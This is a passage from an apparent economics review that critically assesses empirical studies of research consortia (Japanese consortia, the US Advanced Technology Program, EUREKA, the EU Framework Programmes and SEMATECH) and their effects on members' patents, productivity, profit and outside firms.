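The third column uses the regression above. Its coefficient of 0.636 compares a consortium whose members have identical patent mixes with one whose members have nothing in common, a larger difference than most consortia show. A more realistic change is one standard deviation, or 0.211, which would raise the similarity of an average consortium's members from 0.47 to 0.68. Since *e*<sup>0.636 × 0.211</sup> is 1.14, such a consortium's members gain 14 per cent more patents, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 9 to 20 per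 cent.

The estimate implies that a one-standard-deviation (0.169) increase in product-market proximity reduces patents by 8 per cent, with an interval of 3 to 13 per cent. Firms with similar technology often sell similar products, so a ministry that recruits firms for their similar technology may also bring together firms with similar products. If both kinds of proximity rose by one standard deviation, members would still obtain about 6 per cent more patents.

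These intervals are probably too narrow. The third column has 1,910 observations, one for each firm in each consortium, but only about 145 different proximity values, because all members of a consortium share the same figures. The tables include no note of a correction for this. If the true standard errors were twice as large, the result for technological proximity would still be statistically significant, but the result for rivalry would not.

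The last column adds a fixed effect for each consortium, which removes anything that all its members share, such as a fast-growing field. Branstetter and Sakakibara calculated each member's proximity to the others and tested whether the members closest to the rest gained most. A rise of 0.1 in technological proximity is associated with 11 per cent more patents in this column, compared with 7 per cent in the third, though the two estimates are within each other's margins of error.

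The result is therefore unlikely to arise only because ministries brought similar firms together in promising fields. But in a consortium on lasers, the members closest to the others may be laser specialists whose patenting was already growing faster.

Rivalry is no longer statistically significant once consortium fixed effects are included. The estimate hardly changes, from −0.474 to −0.464, but its standard error doubles. When Branstetter and Sakakibara repeated this test with Japanese patents, they again could not distinguish the effect of rivalry from zero. They suggest that errors in measuring rivalry may partly explain this.

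### Basic research and managers' hindsight

To study how consortia worked, Branstetter and Sakakibara used Sakakibara's survey, in which research managers rated their projects on five-point scales. They combined several of the answers into an index of how basic the research was. The index covers only 53 consortia.

The coefficient on basic research is 0.604 (0.104). Members of a consortium whose research was one standard deviation (0.537 index points) more basic obtained 38 per cent more patents, with an interval of 24 to 54 per cent. The estimate falls slightly, to 0.534 (0.122), when the regression also includes the survey's measures of central organisation and of the range of industries represented.

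The estimates of 38 per cent for basic research and 14 per cent for technological proximity come from different samples, so comparing them may overstate how much more basic research matters. In the regression that gives 38 per cent, an increase of one standard deviation in technological proximity is associated with 30 per cent more patenting.

In this smaller sample the estimated effect of rivalry becomes positive, between 0.19 and 0.69, with standard errors of about 0.5. The change of sign may come from the particular consortia surveyed, since the number of observations falls from 1,910 to 531. Or rivalry may do less harm to basic research, because firms that compete today may not compete in the products that come out of it.

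Central organisation shows no clear effect on patenting. The managers reported whether a project had a central laboratory, how often researchers from different companies met and how tightly the administrators controlled the work. A consortium one standard deviation more centralised had about 3 per cent more patents, but the interval runs from 7 per cent fewer to 14 per cent more.

Consortia drawn from a wider mix of industries raised patenting less, though this result also becomes statistically insignificant when all the survey measures are included. Sakakibara found that firms spent more on research after joining consortia with diverse members, but the extra spending may not have led to more patents in the targeted fields.

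The managers' answers could reflect hindsight. They rated projects that had ended or were nearly complete in 1992, and the patent data stop in 1994, so the managers probably knew about many of the patents counted. They judged where the project's outcomes, rather than its plans, fell between basic and applied research. They also rated how ambitious the goal had been, and a manager who was proud of the results might remember the goal as more ambitious than it was.

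But hindsight could also make the estimated advantage of basic research too small, because managers might describe a project as applied if it quickly led to useful patents. Averaging the answers from one project's managers reduces individual errors but doesn't remove a bias they share.

The managers were also asked how developed the industry was, which is a problem because patenting may grow faster in a young industry with or without a consortium. Part of the 38 per cent could therefore come from the growth of new fields. Consortium fixed effects cannot correct this because every member of a consortium has the same score. A better test would compare projects within the same field, using ratings of the original proposals by outside experts who did not know the results.

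### Does design matter more than money?

Branstetter and Sakakibara conclude that a consortium's design appears to matter more than its budget. In the regression with firm fixed effects and US patents, the coefficient on the budget is only 0.027 (0.007). Budgets and patents are both in logarithms, so doubling the budget is associated with about 2 per cent more patents.

They warn in a footnote that their rough spending data could explain this. Each budget was spread evenly over the members, so they could not compare a member that spent heavily with one that spent little. Random errors in recorded spending also tend to make its effect look smaller than it is.

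If this warning is right, the estimated effect of spending should be larger where the spending data are better. Branstetter and Sakakibara consider the errors slightly less serious when they treat each consortium as a whole, because they do not have to divide its budget among firms. The budget coefficient in that regression is 0.281 (0.044), about ten times the firm-level estimate. Doubling the budget is associated with 21.5 per cent more patents, about the same as the 22 per cent associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in technological proximity. Doubling is a modest change, since the largest budget was about 2,000 times the smallest.

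This larger estimate does not prove that bigger budgets raise patenting, because the regression cannot control for differences between firms. Ministries may have given the biggest budgets to the strongest companies. When Branstetter and Sakakibara followed whole consortia from year to year, the coefficient was slightly negative, at −0.037 (0.019).

The evidence therefore does not establish that design matters more than money. *The Structure and Performance of U.S. Research Joint Ventures* (Adams and Link, 2017) cites the article as finding that budgets drive patenting, which fits the whole-consortium estimate but contradicts the article's own conclusion.

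### The US Advanced Technology Program

Sakakibara and Branstetter tested the effect of technological proximity again in their study of the American Advanced Technology Program. Its consortia lasted just over four years on average, compared with seven in Japan. They typically combined one large firm with several small ones and university researchers, and the firms organised the projects themselves.

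Members again patented more in the targeted fields when their technologies were similar. The first estimate is 0.343 (0.019), so a rise of 0.211 in proximity, the Japanese standard deviation, is associated with 7.5 per cent more patents. But the coefficient drops to 0.091 (0.020) with a calendar-year trend in the regression, and the same rise in proximity is then associated with only 2 per cent more patents. Most of the apparent benefit therefore comes from differences between earlier and later years. Patent counts fell steeply at the end of the period because the data include only patents granted by 1996, when many recent applications were still pending.

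The standard errors make even this small effect look more certain than it is. Sakakibara and Branstetter used a Poisson model, which assumes that the variance of a patent count equals its expected value, but the variance is usually much larger.

Another problem is that the proximity measure uses each firm's patents from 1980 to 1995, including those the firm applied for during the projects. If a laser consortium leads all its members to file more laser patents, their patent mixes become more alike. Similar technology would then be a result of the consortium's success as well as a possible cause.

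Their report also includes new estimates from the Japanese data. The estimate for technological proximity is 0.497 (0.250) in one specification but close to zero, at 0.020 (0.284), in another, so the result is less robust than the 2002 article suggests. *Measuring the impact of US research consortia* (Nakamura, Sakakibara and Branstetter, 2003) also finds that proximity helped, but it studies the same American programme and so is not independent confirmation.

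Larger budgets were associated with fewer patents in the American data. Sakakibara and Branstetter think this is because the programme expanded in its later years, when the patent data were incomplete. But the estimate hardly changed when they included a straight-line trend over calendar years, which should have removed part of any such distortion. That trend may not have captured the sudden fall in patent counts at the end of the period.

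Firms in the programme also reported what they gained from working together. Consortia whose members said that collaboration stimulated creative thinking had more patents, with a coefficient of 0.382 (0.090). Those whose members said they had avoided redundant research had fewer, with a coefficient of −0.285 (0.054). The gains therefore seem to come more from new knowledge than from avoided duplication.

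However, consortia that reported saving money and time also had more patents. Avoiding redundant work is one way to save money, so it is hard to separate the two in a regression. Sakakibara and Branstetter say the negative result is difficult to interpret. They also warn that a project's success or failure may have influenced firms' answers, some of which came only when the projects closed.

### How competitors organise joint research

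The American programme was not a good test of rivalry, because few of its consortia brought direct competitors together. Majewski's *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?* examines what rivals agree to do when they cooperate, using contracts from 142 ventures that had registered with the US antitrust authorities to reduce the damages they could face in a lawsuit.

Majewski measures rivalry by squaring each industry's share of a venture's members and adding up the results. Four members from one industry score 1, two from each of two industries score 0.5, and four from four different industries score 0.25. Nearly half the ventures outsourced their research to a third party. Majewski reports that a one standard deviation increase in rivalry (0.24) raises the probability of outsourcing from 47 to nearly 72 per cent.

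That figure appears to leave out part of her regression, which allows the effect of rivalry to depend on the number of members. The increase of 25 percentage points comes entirely from the main coefficient (0.24 × 1.039), but the regression subtracts 0.140 from that coefficient for each member. The same rise in rivalry then increases the probability by about 18 points in a venture with two members and by only 1 point in one with seven, the average size. With all her control variables included, the effect disappears at about five members. Her evidence suggests that competitors are more likely to outsource research when only a few firms take part.

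Only 19 of 128 ventures let scientists or engineers move between members' laboratories. Rivals were less likely to allow this, though again the effect disappears at about seven members. Rivalry had no clear effect on whether members licensed their existing patents to one another. Majewski thinks firms may exchange such licences mainly to avoid lawsuits rather than to learn.

When members outsource, they can divide the cost of work that each might otherwise have done alone, as the sharing hypothesis describes. But their researchers have less chance to learn from one another. If the contractor holds the patents, those patents won't be included in the members' counts, which could be one reason patenting is lower among rivals.

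The sample may not be typical, because only 15 per cent of registered ventures attached their contracts. Nearly a third of the sampled ventures dealt with pollution or emissions, where competitors may share research mainly to meet the same regulation.

Adams and Link later tested the role of rivalry using a 2004 survey of 397 firms in 142 ventures supported by the Advanced Technology Program. On average, a firm had obtained 0.66 patents from its project. New products had earned only 9 per cent of the projects' cost, although 42.5 per cent of respondents expected revenue in the next five years. About 31 per cent said that new intellectual property from the project was not protected, and Adams and Link found that this lack of protection led to fewer patents.

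They blame the poor returns on potential rivalry between partners. They found no sign that extra investment by one partner increased the others' sales, as it should have if the partners had developed products together. They conclude that firms did the research together and then commercialised it separately, and that ventures between suppliers and customers are more likely to succeed.

The evidence on rivalry is mostly indirect. Few firms named a competitor as their most important partner, so Adams and Link rely on signs such as unprotected intellectual property and on whether the main partner was a customer. Low sales could also have other causes. The programme deliberately chose research that firms would not have funded alone because they expected little profit from it, and a fifth of the projects were still unfinished when the firms answered the survey.

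## European programmes and their members' patents, productivity and profit

Japanese consortia seemed to raise patenting most when their research was basic, whereas in Europe the better results come from consortia whose projects are close to a finished product. These findings may not conflict, because most of the European studies measure productivity, profit or sales instead of patents and follow firms for a shorter time.

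### EUREKA and the Framework Programmes

In EUREKA, firms propose their own projects, and each partner seeks public funding in its own country. Denmark, for example, had a special funding scheme for EUREKA participants until 2000, after which Danish firms had to apply to other national schemes. EUREKA also includes large clusters of projects in fields such as software. EUREKA and the EU jointly run Eurostars, a scheme for small firms that do research.

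The European Commission chooses the subjects of Framework Programme projects and publishes calls for proposals on them. Groups of firms, universities and research institutes can apply only on those subjects. According to *European Cooperative R&D and Firm Performance* (Aguiar and Gagnepain, 2017), a project in the Fifth Framework Programme needed at least two independent organisations from different countries, and the partners had to share all their research with one another. The Commission usually reimbursed a set percentage of their costs.

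The first programme, which began in 1984, had a budget of €3.75 billion. The fifth had €14.96 billion for 1998 to 2002, equal to almost 2 per cent of research spending in the countries that now make up the EU and Britain. Most of the earlier programmes' research was "pre-competitive", meaning any commercial use was five to ten years away.

The fifth programme also had a large information technology scheme, which was closer to the market. One of its projects, led by Nokia, developed a portable device that combined a mobile phone with an electronic organiser and gave users information about traffic and parking. In Aguiar and Gagnepain's sample, the average project in this scheme had nearly nine partners, lasted 27 months and cost €3 million, of which the Commission paid €1.64 million. If split equally, the cost was about €342,000 per partner, including €187,000 paid by the Commission.

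Spillover theory suggests that the Framework Programmes should benefit their members more than EUREKA does, because joint budgets should raise spending most on early research. But EUREKA's results can reach customers sooner, which matters a great deal if a study measures profit after two or three years.

### Gains among EUREKA members

Benfratello and Sembenelli (2002), in *Research Joint Ventures and Firm Level Performance*, compared firms in EUREKA and in the Third and Fourth Framework Programmes. Taking part in EUREKA was associated with higher labour productivity and a higher price-cost margin (the share of the price left after production costs). Firms in the Framework Programmes showed no clear pattern.

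An earlier version, Benfratello and Sembenelli (2000), also reported that EUREKA members had higher total factor productivity, but the summary of the published article mentions only labour productivity. Labour productivity rises when a firm buys machines that let fewer workers make the same amount. Total factor productivity rises only if the firm gets more out of the same workers and equipment, so a gain in it would be better evidence that members had learned something.

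The comparison probably came too early to measure the commercial results of the Framework Programmes. It covered 1992 to 1996, according to Aguiar and Gagnepain, while the Fourth Framework Programme ran from 1994 to 1998. If results took five to ten years to reach the market, even those of a project that began in 1990, at the start of the third programme, would have arrived only between 1995 and 2000.

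The two groups of firms may also have differed from the start. A firm with a promising product can propose a EUREKA project to finish it, and its profit might have risen anyway. A firm that answers a Commission call has to fit its research to the subject of the call. To separate the programme's effect from differences between firms, a researcher would need to follow firms that took part in both programmes, as Branstetter and Sakakibara did with Japanese firms that joined several consortia.

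Bayona-Sáez and García-Marco (2010), in *Assessing the effectiveness of the Eureka Program*, studied 866 European firms from 1994 to 2003, 284 of which completed a EUREKA project. Their regression controlled for each firm's performance in earlier years. They found that, across the sample, completing a project raised return on assets (profit divided by the value of what a firm owns), but only a year after the project ended. Manufacturers also gained a year later, while other firms gained in the year they finished.

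The delay fits gains from new products or processes better than savings on duplicated research, which should have raised profit while the project was running. However, the study measures the effect of completing a project. Firms in financial trouble are more likely to abandon a project, so those that finished may have been healthier.

*Comparative Analysis of Firms' Participation in National and International Programmes* compares Spanish firms in EUREKA with Spanish firms in national research programmes. Both kinds of programme promoted technological innovation, but the EUREKA firms had higher labour productivity and returns on assets. Both groups had public support, so support alone is less likely to explain the gap. However, the firms that could find foreign partners may have been stronger to begin with.

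A later evaluation, ITEA's *The impact of participation in EUREKA Cluster projects* (2017), reports that the turnover of participants in EUREKA projects between 2001 and 2015 developed significantly better than that of other firms. ITEA is a EUREKA cluster and has an interest in such a result. Turnover is also a weak measure of what members learned, since a firm can raise it by hiring more people and selling more of the same product without becoming more productive.

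### New products and research budgets in the Framework Programmes

Dekker and Kleinknecht (2008), in *The EU Framework Programs*, tested whether the Fourth and Fifth Framework Programmes led to more new products. They used the Community Innovation Survey, in which European firms report on their research and sales, and linked firms' answers for 2000 and 2004. Their main regression covers 1,176 Dutch, 494 German and 1,217 French firms. The outcome is sales per employee of new-to-market products that the firm introduced between 2002 and 2004. This is closer to a consortium's purpose than total productivity is, and it excludes copies of products that competitors already sold.

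Dekker and Kleinknecht call Framework participants the elite of European innovators. These firms were larger than others, spent more on research than was normal in their industry, were more likely to hold patents and exported more often.

To deal with this selection, they used a method developed by the economist James Heckman. It estimates how likely each firm is to enter the group under study, then uses that estimate to correct the main regression. But their published selection equation includes Framework Programme participation as an explanatory variable, so it can't be predicting participation. It seems to correct for which firms report new products at all. Their other controls remove some differences between participants and non-participants, but unobserved ones remain.

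The estimated effects of participation vary widely, and none is significant at the 5 per cent level. German participants had less than half the new-product sales of comparable non-participants, while Dutch participants with below-average research intensity had nearly three times as much. For Dutch participants with above-average research intensity, the estimate is close to zero, but the margin of error runs from about half the sales of non-participants to more than double. Dekker and Kleinknecht conclude that the programmes had hardly any impact, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a large gain or a large loss.

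Their regression also controls for a firm's new-product sales in 2000. They assume that the programmes had not yet affected those sales, which is doubtful for the Fourth Framework Programme because it had started six years earlier. If a project had already raised a firm's new-product sales by 2000 and they stayed high, the control would remove that gain from the estimated effect.

Dekker and Kleinknecht offer another reason for the weak results. A firm has little reason to share its safest and most profitable projects, so it will do those alone and bring in partners when it lacks the knowledge or the risk is too high. Surveys and case studies of participants confirm that Framework projects were more complex and risky than the firms' other research. Dekker and Kleinknecht therefore find it encouraging that participants did not sell fewer new products than other firms.

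This goes further than their data support. They measured all of a firm's new products together and could not tell which came from a Framework project. In a large company, one such project could produce no sales without visibly changing the total.

The effect on research spending was clearer, at least in small firms. Among firms with fewer than 100 employees, participation roughly doubled research intensity between 2000 and 2004 in the Netherlands and Germany, although the Dutch estimate is not quite significant at the 5 per cent level. Read the same way, the French estimate implies almost a sixfold increase, which is hard to believe and shows how imprecise these figures are. Larger firms showed no significant change. For Dutch firms with 500 or more employees, the estimate is compatible with anything from a cut of nearly half to a doubling, so it cannot show whether large members saved money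 by sharing research.

The grant alone could produce this pattern. In the information technology projects, the average partner's grant came to about €82,000 a year. Spending that grant would double the research budget of a firm that had been spending €80,000 a year, but would add only 0.4 per cent to the budget of a firm that had been spending €20 million. The partner also had to put about €68,000 a year of its own into the project, but it could take this from other research. The survey did not record how much each firm received, so Dekker and Kleinknecht could not measure whether firms added their own money or merely spent the Commission's.

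### A large estimate for information technology

Aguiar and Gagnepain expected better results from the Fifth Framework Programme's information technology scheme because industry led most of its projects. They matched project records to company accounts and kept 379 firms that had joined only one project. For comparison, they drew other firms at random from a database of the 250,000 largest companies in Europe. The participants were much larger, averaging 8,135 employees in 1999, while firms in the database averaged 377. Aguiar and Gagnepain say rejected applicants would have been the ideal comparison group, but they had no record of them.

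Among participants with data for both periods, labour productivity was 23.6 per cent higher on average during the project than before it. Productivity was also growing at other firms, so this increase does not measure the programme's effect. Participants' profit margins hardly changed.

In a regression that controls for firm size, equipment, industry and country, participants are 19 per cent more productive than other firms. Aguiar and Gagnepain did not trust this estimate either, because firms may join for reasons that don't appear in their accounts. They therefore used the funding available to each industry as an instrument, assuming that it affects productivity only by making firms more likely to join.

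With this instrument, the estimated gain in labour productivity rises to 55 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 14 to 111 per cent. The abstract reports a gain of at least 44.4 per cent, but applying the paper's formula to the lower of its two main coefficients, 0.440, gives 55 per cent.

The instrument has a serious weakness because it partly measures how many firms from each industry joined the programme. Aguiar and Gagnepain could not observe how much money was available to each industry, so they added up the funding of all projects in which its firms took part. An industry with ten firms in ten separate projects worth €1.6 million each would have €16 million of "available" funding, while an industry with one such project would have €1.6 million. If industries that used a lot of information technology both joined more often and became more productive after 2000, the estimated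 effect of the programme would include their productivity growth.

Aguiar and Gagnepain argue that the Commission chose its subjects for their social importance, without regard to industries' performance. They also show that industries with more funding had not been more productive beforehand. This makes it less likely that money went to industries already ahead, but it doesn't rule out that the same industries grew faster afterwards.

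Even if the instrument is valid, the estimate applies only to firms that joined because more money was available. Aguiar and Gagnepain think these were often less productive firms taking part for the first time. When they removed firms with low initial productivity from the sample, the estimated gain shrank and sometimes disappeared. That fits their explanation, but it could also be because firms whose productivity is temporarily low often recover without help.

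The size of the gain is also implausible. The median participant produced about €52,000 of added value per employee before joining. In a firm of 100 people at that level, a 55 per cent rise would be worth nearly €2.9 million a year, while the average partner's share of the project cost €342,000 in total. A firm that expected to earn back eight times the cost every year would hardly need a subsidy to take part, unless it had no other way to raise the money.

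The profit results support the same conclusion. On a rough calculation from the participants' average sales, a productivity gain of this size would raise the profit margin by about 12 percentage points if none of it went to workers or paid for equipment. But the estimated effect is a fall of 2 points, and the confidence interval excludes a rise of more than about 1.5 points. A gain that large would have had to go mostly to wages or capital costs, and Aguiar and Gagnepain do not show that it did.

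Difference-in-differences estimates showed no significant effect on productivity or profit. Only a small fraction of participants had data from both before and during the project, so a moderate gain would be hard to detect. Still, this method removes lasting differences between firms, and it gives a better idea of what happened to the average participant than the instrumental-variable estimate does.

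Barajas, Huergo and Moreno reached a more modest conclusion about Spanish manufacturers between 1995 and 2005. According to Aguiar and Gagnepain's summary of the study, Framework participation improved firms' technological capabilities, and firms with better capabilities had higher labour productivity, but participation had no direct effect on productivity. This would make sense if members needed time to use what they learned, though firms with growing capabilities may also have been more likely to join.

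### The grant and the collaboration

A researcher needs to observe firms that had a grant or partners, one without the other, to separate the effects of the two. The figures in this invented example are average patents per firm.

| | No subsidy | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 10 | 12 |
| Collaborates | 13 | 16 |

A study that compares subsidised consortium members with firms that neither collaborate nor receive a subsidy would find a gain of 6 patents. Comparing members with subsidised firms that work alone would show a gain of 4, the effect of collaboration on firms that already have a subsidy. Comparing them with firms that collaborate without a subsidy would show a gain of 3, the effect of the subsidy on firms that already collaborate. These estimates are valid only if the four groups of firms are otherwise alike.

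Aguiar and Gagnepain's estimates correspond to the gain of 6, and they acknowledge that they cannot divide it between the grant and the collaboration. The firms might have gained as much by collaborating without the grant. Aguiar and Gagnepain reply that some small firms could not have afforded to take part without it. For those firms, the effect of the grant therefore includes everything they gain from their partners.

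Dekker and Kleinknecht come closer to separating the effect of collaboration from that of subsidy, because their regression has one set of terms for collaboration of any kind and another for the Framework Programmes. They tested collaboration with suppliers, customers, competitors and universities in each of the three countries. None of the twelve estimates shows a significant effect on sales of new products, and ten are slightly negative. The Framework terms, which measure what the programme and its grant added to ordinary collaboration, are not significant either. But some of the firms that collaborated outside the Framework Programmes may have had national subsidies, so this comparison may also mix subsidised and unsubsidised collaboration.

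Studies of subsidies suggest that money can raise research spending without a consortium. Dekker and Kleinknecht cite research on Sweden by Lööf and Heshmati, who found that public funds increased total research, but only in small firms. Using matching combined with difference-in-differences, Aerts and Schmidt found that subsidised firms in Germany and Flanders did significantly more research than others. The rise in small firms' budgets after they joined a Framework Programme is therefore weak evidence that collaboration made them want to do more research.

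There is some evidence that collaboration itself can improve productivity. According to Aguiar and Gagnepain, Cincera and colleagues found that Belgian firms with international research partners had faster productivity growth than their own research spending would explain. The gains came mainly from working with customers, suppliers and other companies. But firms choose their partners, and a company with a good product will find it easier to attract them.

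EUREKA could provide a cleaner test of the effect of funding, because its members depend on national funding. If only one of two partners in a project received a grant, both would still have access to the same collaboration. A difference in their later research spending would more likely reflect the grant, provided the other partner had not been turned down because it was weaker. Denmark's closure of its special scheme for EUREKA members offers a similar test, since Danish firms' access to money changed while the rules for collaboration stayed the same.

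### Why patents and productivity can disagree

A consortium can lead to more patents without any visible change in productivity. Researchers can count patents in the field a project targeted, but they can usually measure productivity only for the whole company.

An average share in one of the information technology projects cost €342,000. The table shows what would happen if such a share were so successful that it added that amount to the firm's output every year, assuming that each employee produces €52,000 of added value.

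| Employees | Value added before the project | Rise in labour productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | €2.6 million | 13 per cent |
| 500 | €26 million | 1.3 per cent |
| 8,000 | €416 million | 0.08 per cent |

In Aguiar and Gagnepain's simplest regression, an effect has to be about 8 per cent to be statistically significant, and their other method needs a much larger one. Neither method could detect the gain in the two larger firms, even though the project pays for itself every year. The company with 8,000 employees would have to earn about a hundred times the project's cost each year before the gain was detectable. An estimate of zero for large firms is therefore almost no evidence about whether their consortia were worthwhile.

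The delay between research and sales makes the problem worse. Firms apply for patents during the research or soon afterwards, but a new product has to be developed, manufactured and sold before it affects productivity. Until then, the firm may even look less productive, since it is paying people for work that brings in no money yet. By the time sales begin, the firm will have started many other projects, and its partners may have left the industry.

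Aguiar and Gagnepain measured productivity up to four years after a firm joined to see how the effect changed over time. With the instrument, the estimated gain rises from 55 per cent without a delay to 73 per cent after four years. In the simpler regression, the advantage falls from 19 to 12 per cent over the same period. They interpret the rise as a sign that the benefits grow, but the margin of error after four years runs from a slight loss to a tripling of productivity. The 55 per cent gain without a delay is also suspicious, because the average project took more than two years to finish.

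Some patents are weak evidence of innovation. Dekker and Kleinknecht cite earlier research by Brouwer and Kleinknecht, who found that firms with research partners were more likely to apply for patents than firms without partners that had the same innovative output, probably because they did not trust their partners and wanted to protect what they already knew before starting to work together.

Other consortia may create knowledge that nobody patents. The Seventh Framework Programme (2007–2013) led to 1,700 registrations of intellectual property and more than 165,000 scientific papers, according to an independent evaluation described in Science|Business' *Economic impact of EU's €55B Framework 7 R&D programme 'quite substantial'*. Its budget was €55 billion, or about €32 million per registration. Much of that money went to research that scientists were expected to publish, so a patent count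 would make the programme look like a failure.

The same evaluation estimated that each euro spent would bring in about €11. This is far more optimistic than the studies of individual firms, but it is a 25-year projection that includes benefits to the whole European economy. It could therefore be right even if a study finds no change in members' productivity after four years. When the programmes were 41 years old, Science|Business looked at them again in *We made a list of the programmes’ greatest hits*, and its writer admitted having no clear answer on whether they worked.

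Whether the two measures agree can also depend on the kind of partner. Belderbos, Carree and Lokshin found that Dutch firms' collaboration with suppliers and competitors raised labour productivity growth, while collaboration with universities had no significant effect on it. But as Dekker and Kleinknecht point out, the same study found that working with universities increased sales of products that were new to the market, a benefit that looking only at productivity would have missed.

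Finally, weak controls are more likely to bias estimates of productivity than counts of patents. A firm's value added per employee depends on its prices, its customers and the state of the economy as well as its research. The information technology scheme started around 2000, shortly before many technology companies lost much of their business. Year effects cannot fully correct for this, because participants were mostly large technology users and the comparison firms came from every industry. A fall in sales has less effect on a patent count in a narrow field, although the count can rise because the field is growing.

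### Does closeness to market explain the difference?

| Study | Programme and sample | Outcome | Result for participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benfratello and Sembenelli | EUREKA, 1992–1996 | Labour productivity and price-cost margin | Higher |
| Benfratello and Sembenelli | Third and Fourth Framework Programmes, 1992–1996 | The same | No clear pattern |
| Bayona-Sáez and García-Marco | EUREKA, 866 firms, 284 with a completed project | Return on assets | Higher a year after the project |
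| *Comparative Analysis of Firms’ Participation in National and International Programmes* | EUREKA and national programmes, Spanish firms | Return on assets and labour productivity | Higher in EUREKA |
| ITEA | EUREKA, 2001–2015 | Turnover | Developed better than at other firms |
| Dekker and Kleinknecht | Fourth and Fifth Framework Programmes, three countries | Sales of new products | No significant change |
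| Dekker and Kleinknecht | The same | Research intensity | About doubled in small Dutch and German firms, rose more in small French ones, no significant change in larger firms |
| Barajas, Huergo and Moreno, as summarised by Aguiar and Gagnepain | Framework Programmes, Spanish manufacturers | Labour productivity | Indirect gain through better technology |
| Aguiar and Gagnepain | Fifth Framework Programme, information technology, 379 participants | Labour productivity | 19 or 55 per cent higher, or no significant change, depending on the method |
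| Aguiar and Gagnepain | The same | Profit margin | No gain |

The table appears to support the idea that research has to be close to the market to produce gains. The EUREKA results are all positive, and the one Framework scheme with a large estimated gain was led by industry. Aguiar and Gagnepain make this argument and cite the Dutch and Belgian studies, in which collaboration between companies seemed to improve productivity.

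But they studied only the information technology scheme, not the fifth programme's schemes for energy or the environment, where the research might have been further from the market. If those schemes also gave an estimate of 55 per cent, the cause would have to be something other than closeness to the market, such as a weak instrument. Their estimate also cannot be compared directly with the earlier Framework results, which came from different methods. With difference-in-differences, they found no more than the earlier studies had.

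EUREKA and the Framework Programmes differ in more than their distance from the market. EUREKA firms chose their own subjects and often had to persuade a national government to pay, while universities played a larger part in the Framework Programmes. Any of these differences could affect the results, and so could differences in which firms joined. Dekker and Kleinknecht's data also give reason to doubt that distance from the market explains the results. Collaboration with customers should be about as close to the market as joint research can get, yet in all three countries the firms that did it sold slightly, though not significantly, fewer new products than others.

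Closeness to market probably explains part of the contrast, because it affects how soon a gain appears. A EUREKA project that ends in a product can raise profit a year later, within the period that Bayona-Sáez and García-Marco observed. A Framework project whose results need another five to ten years would still be costing its members money then. The Japanese study covered some consortia for more than a decade and counted patents, which can come before a product, so it had a much better chance of finding benefits from basic research. A fair comparison of the European programmes would need to follow the members of both for at least as long.

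## Effects on outside firms and on competition

Consortia can affect firms that never join them. Outsiders may read the results, buy better equipment that a consortium paid to develop, or lose customers to members whose costs have fallen. A government that helps fund a consortium should count these effects, because it wants the whole economy to benefit. The effects also distort estimates of what members gain, since most studies use outsiders as the comparison group.

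Suppose a consortium raises its members' output by 10 per cent, and outsiders who learn from its results raise theirs by 4 per cent. Comparing the two groups gives an estimated effect of 6 per cent, which understates the members' gain and leaves out the outsiders' gain.

Comparing members with outsiders overstates the effect of membership when members take business from outsiders. In the table, members and outsiders each account for half the industry, so if members sell 5 per cent more because customers switch to them, outsiders sell 5 per cent less, and the comparison gives an effect of 10 per cent.

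| | Effect on members | Effect on outsiders | Measured effect | Effect on the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders learn from the consortium | +10% | +4% | +6% | +7% |
| Members take business from outsiders | +5% | −5% | +10% | 0 |

Someone who saw only the measured effects would prefer the second consortium, which merely moved customers from one group of firms to another.

When consortium members take business from outside firms, this is a bigger problem for studies of sales and profit than for studies of patents, because a firm can usually patent an invention without reducing the number of patents that other firms obtain. For example, ITEA found that the turnover of EUREKA participants developed better than that of other firms, but this could partly reflect customers whom the participants took from those firms.

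In SEMATECH's case, even the direction of the error is unclear. Irwin and Klenow acknowledge that the year terms in their regression absorb any effect SEMATECH had on non-members. If non-members cut their own research intensity by 0.5 points because they could learn from SEMATECH, the members' true cut was 1.9 points, not the estimated 1.4. If non-members instead raised theirs by 1 point to keep up, the members' true cut was only 0.4 points.

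### Did knowledge reach outside firms?

William Spencer, SEMATECH's chairman, and Peter Grindley argued that benefits to outsiders helped to justify the subsidy, because any American company could buy the equipment that SEMATECH had helped to develop. Equipment makers could also sell it abroad. By contrast, according to Irwin and Klenow, Linda Cohen argued in 1994 that subsidised joint ventures concentrate on research whose profits the members can keep, and that a consortium that covers only part of an industry harms the rest.

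John Horrigan's 1996 dissertation offers some evidence on these effects from share prices. He used event studies, which compare a firm's share price around an announcement with the price expected from general market movements. If a share usually moves in line with the market, and it rises 3 per cent on a day when the market rises 1 per cent, the other 2 per cent is counted as the effect of the announcement.

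SEMATECH members that also used chips in their own products, such as IBM, Digital Equipment and Rockwell, had the largest share-price gains from its technical announcements, while specialist chip makers gained little. Flamm and Wang report that Horrigan also found some evidence of gains to non-members, which they consider consistent with significant spillovers.

Competition may explain the difference between members. A computer maker benefits when chips get better or cheaper, whoever makes them, while a specialist chip maker may have to pass its savings on in lower prices. If so, many of SEMATECH's benefits went to the companies and consumers who bought chips, and comparing chip makers' profits would miss those benefits.

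The gains to non-members are harder to interpret. Investors may have expected these firms to use SEMATECH's technology, or they may have taken the announcement as good news about chip technology in general. Share prices also respond only to surprises, so an announcement that investors expected would have had little effect even if the technology was valuable.

SEMATECH could also have affected equipment suppliers. In 1987 some American suppliers formed SEMI/SEMATECH, which had a seat on SEMATECH's board and arranged its projects with suppliers. Flamm and Wang compared the research intensity of SEMI/SEMATECH's members with that of other American suppliers.

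The estimated effect of participation on research intensity was a rise of 0.44 percentage points when every firm counted equally (standard error 2.29) and 1.07 points when firms were weighted by assets (standard error 1.30). The weighted estimate is compatible with effects ranging from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 3.6. Using year-to-year changes with instruments gave an estimated fall of 2.17 points (standard error 3.64). The suppliers made very different products, which helps explain why the estimates are imprecise.

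Suppliers' research could also have increased without raising their research intensity if their sales grew even faster. Executives at several SEMATECH members told the General Accounting Office that they had begun to buy more equipment from American manufacturers because of the consortium.

In Branstetter and Sakakibara's data, Japanese firms outside the consortia also patented more in the targeted technologies after a project began. These firms may have learned from the consortium's members, in which case comparing the two groups understates the consortium's effect. Alternatively, the ministry may have chosen a technology that was already on the rise. Outsiders would then have patented more even without the consortium, and it is correct to subtract their gain from the members' gain.

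A researcher could try to separate these explanations by checking which outside firms gained most. If knowledge was spreading from the consortium, patenting should have risen most among firms that worked closely with its members or cited their patents. If the technology was growing independently of the consortium, patenting should also have risen in countries without a similar consortium, unless the consortium's results had spread there too.

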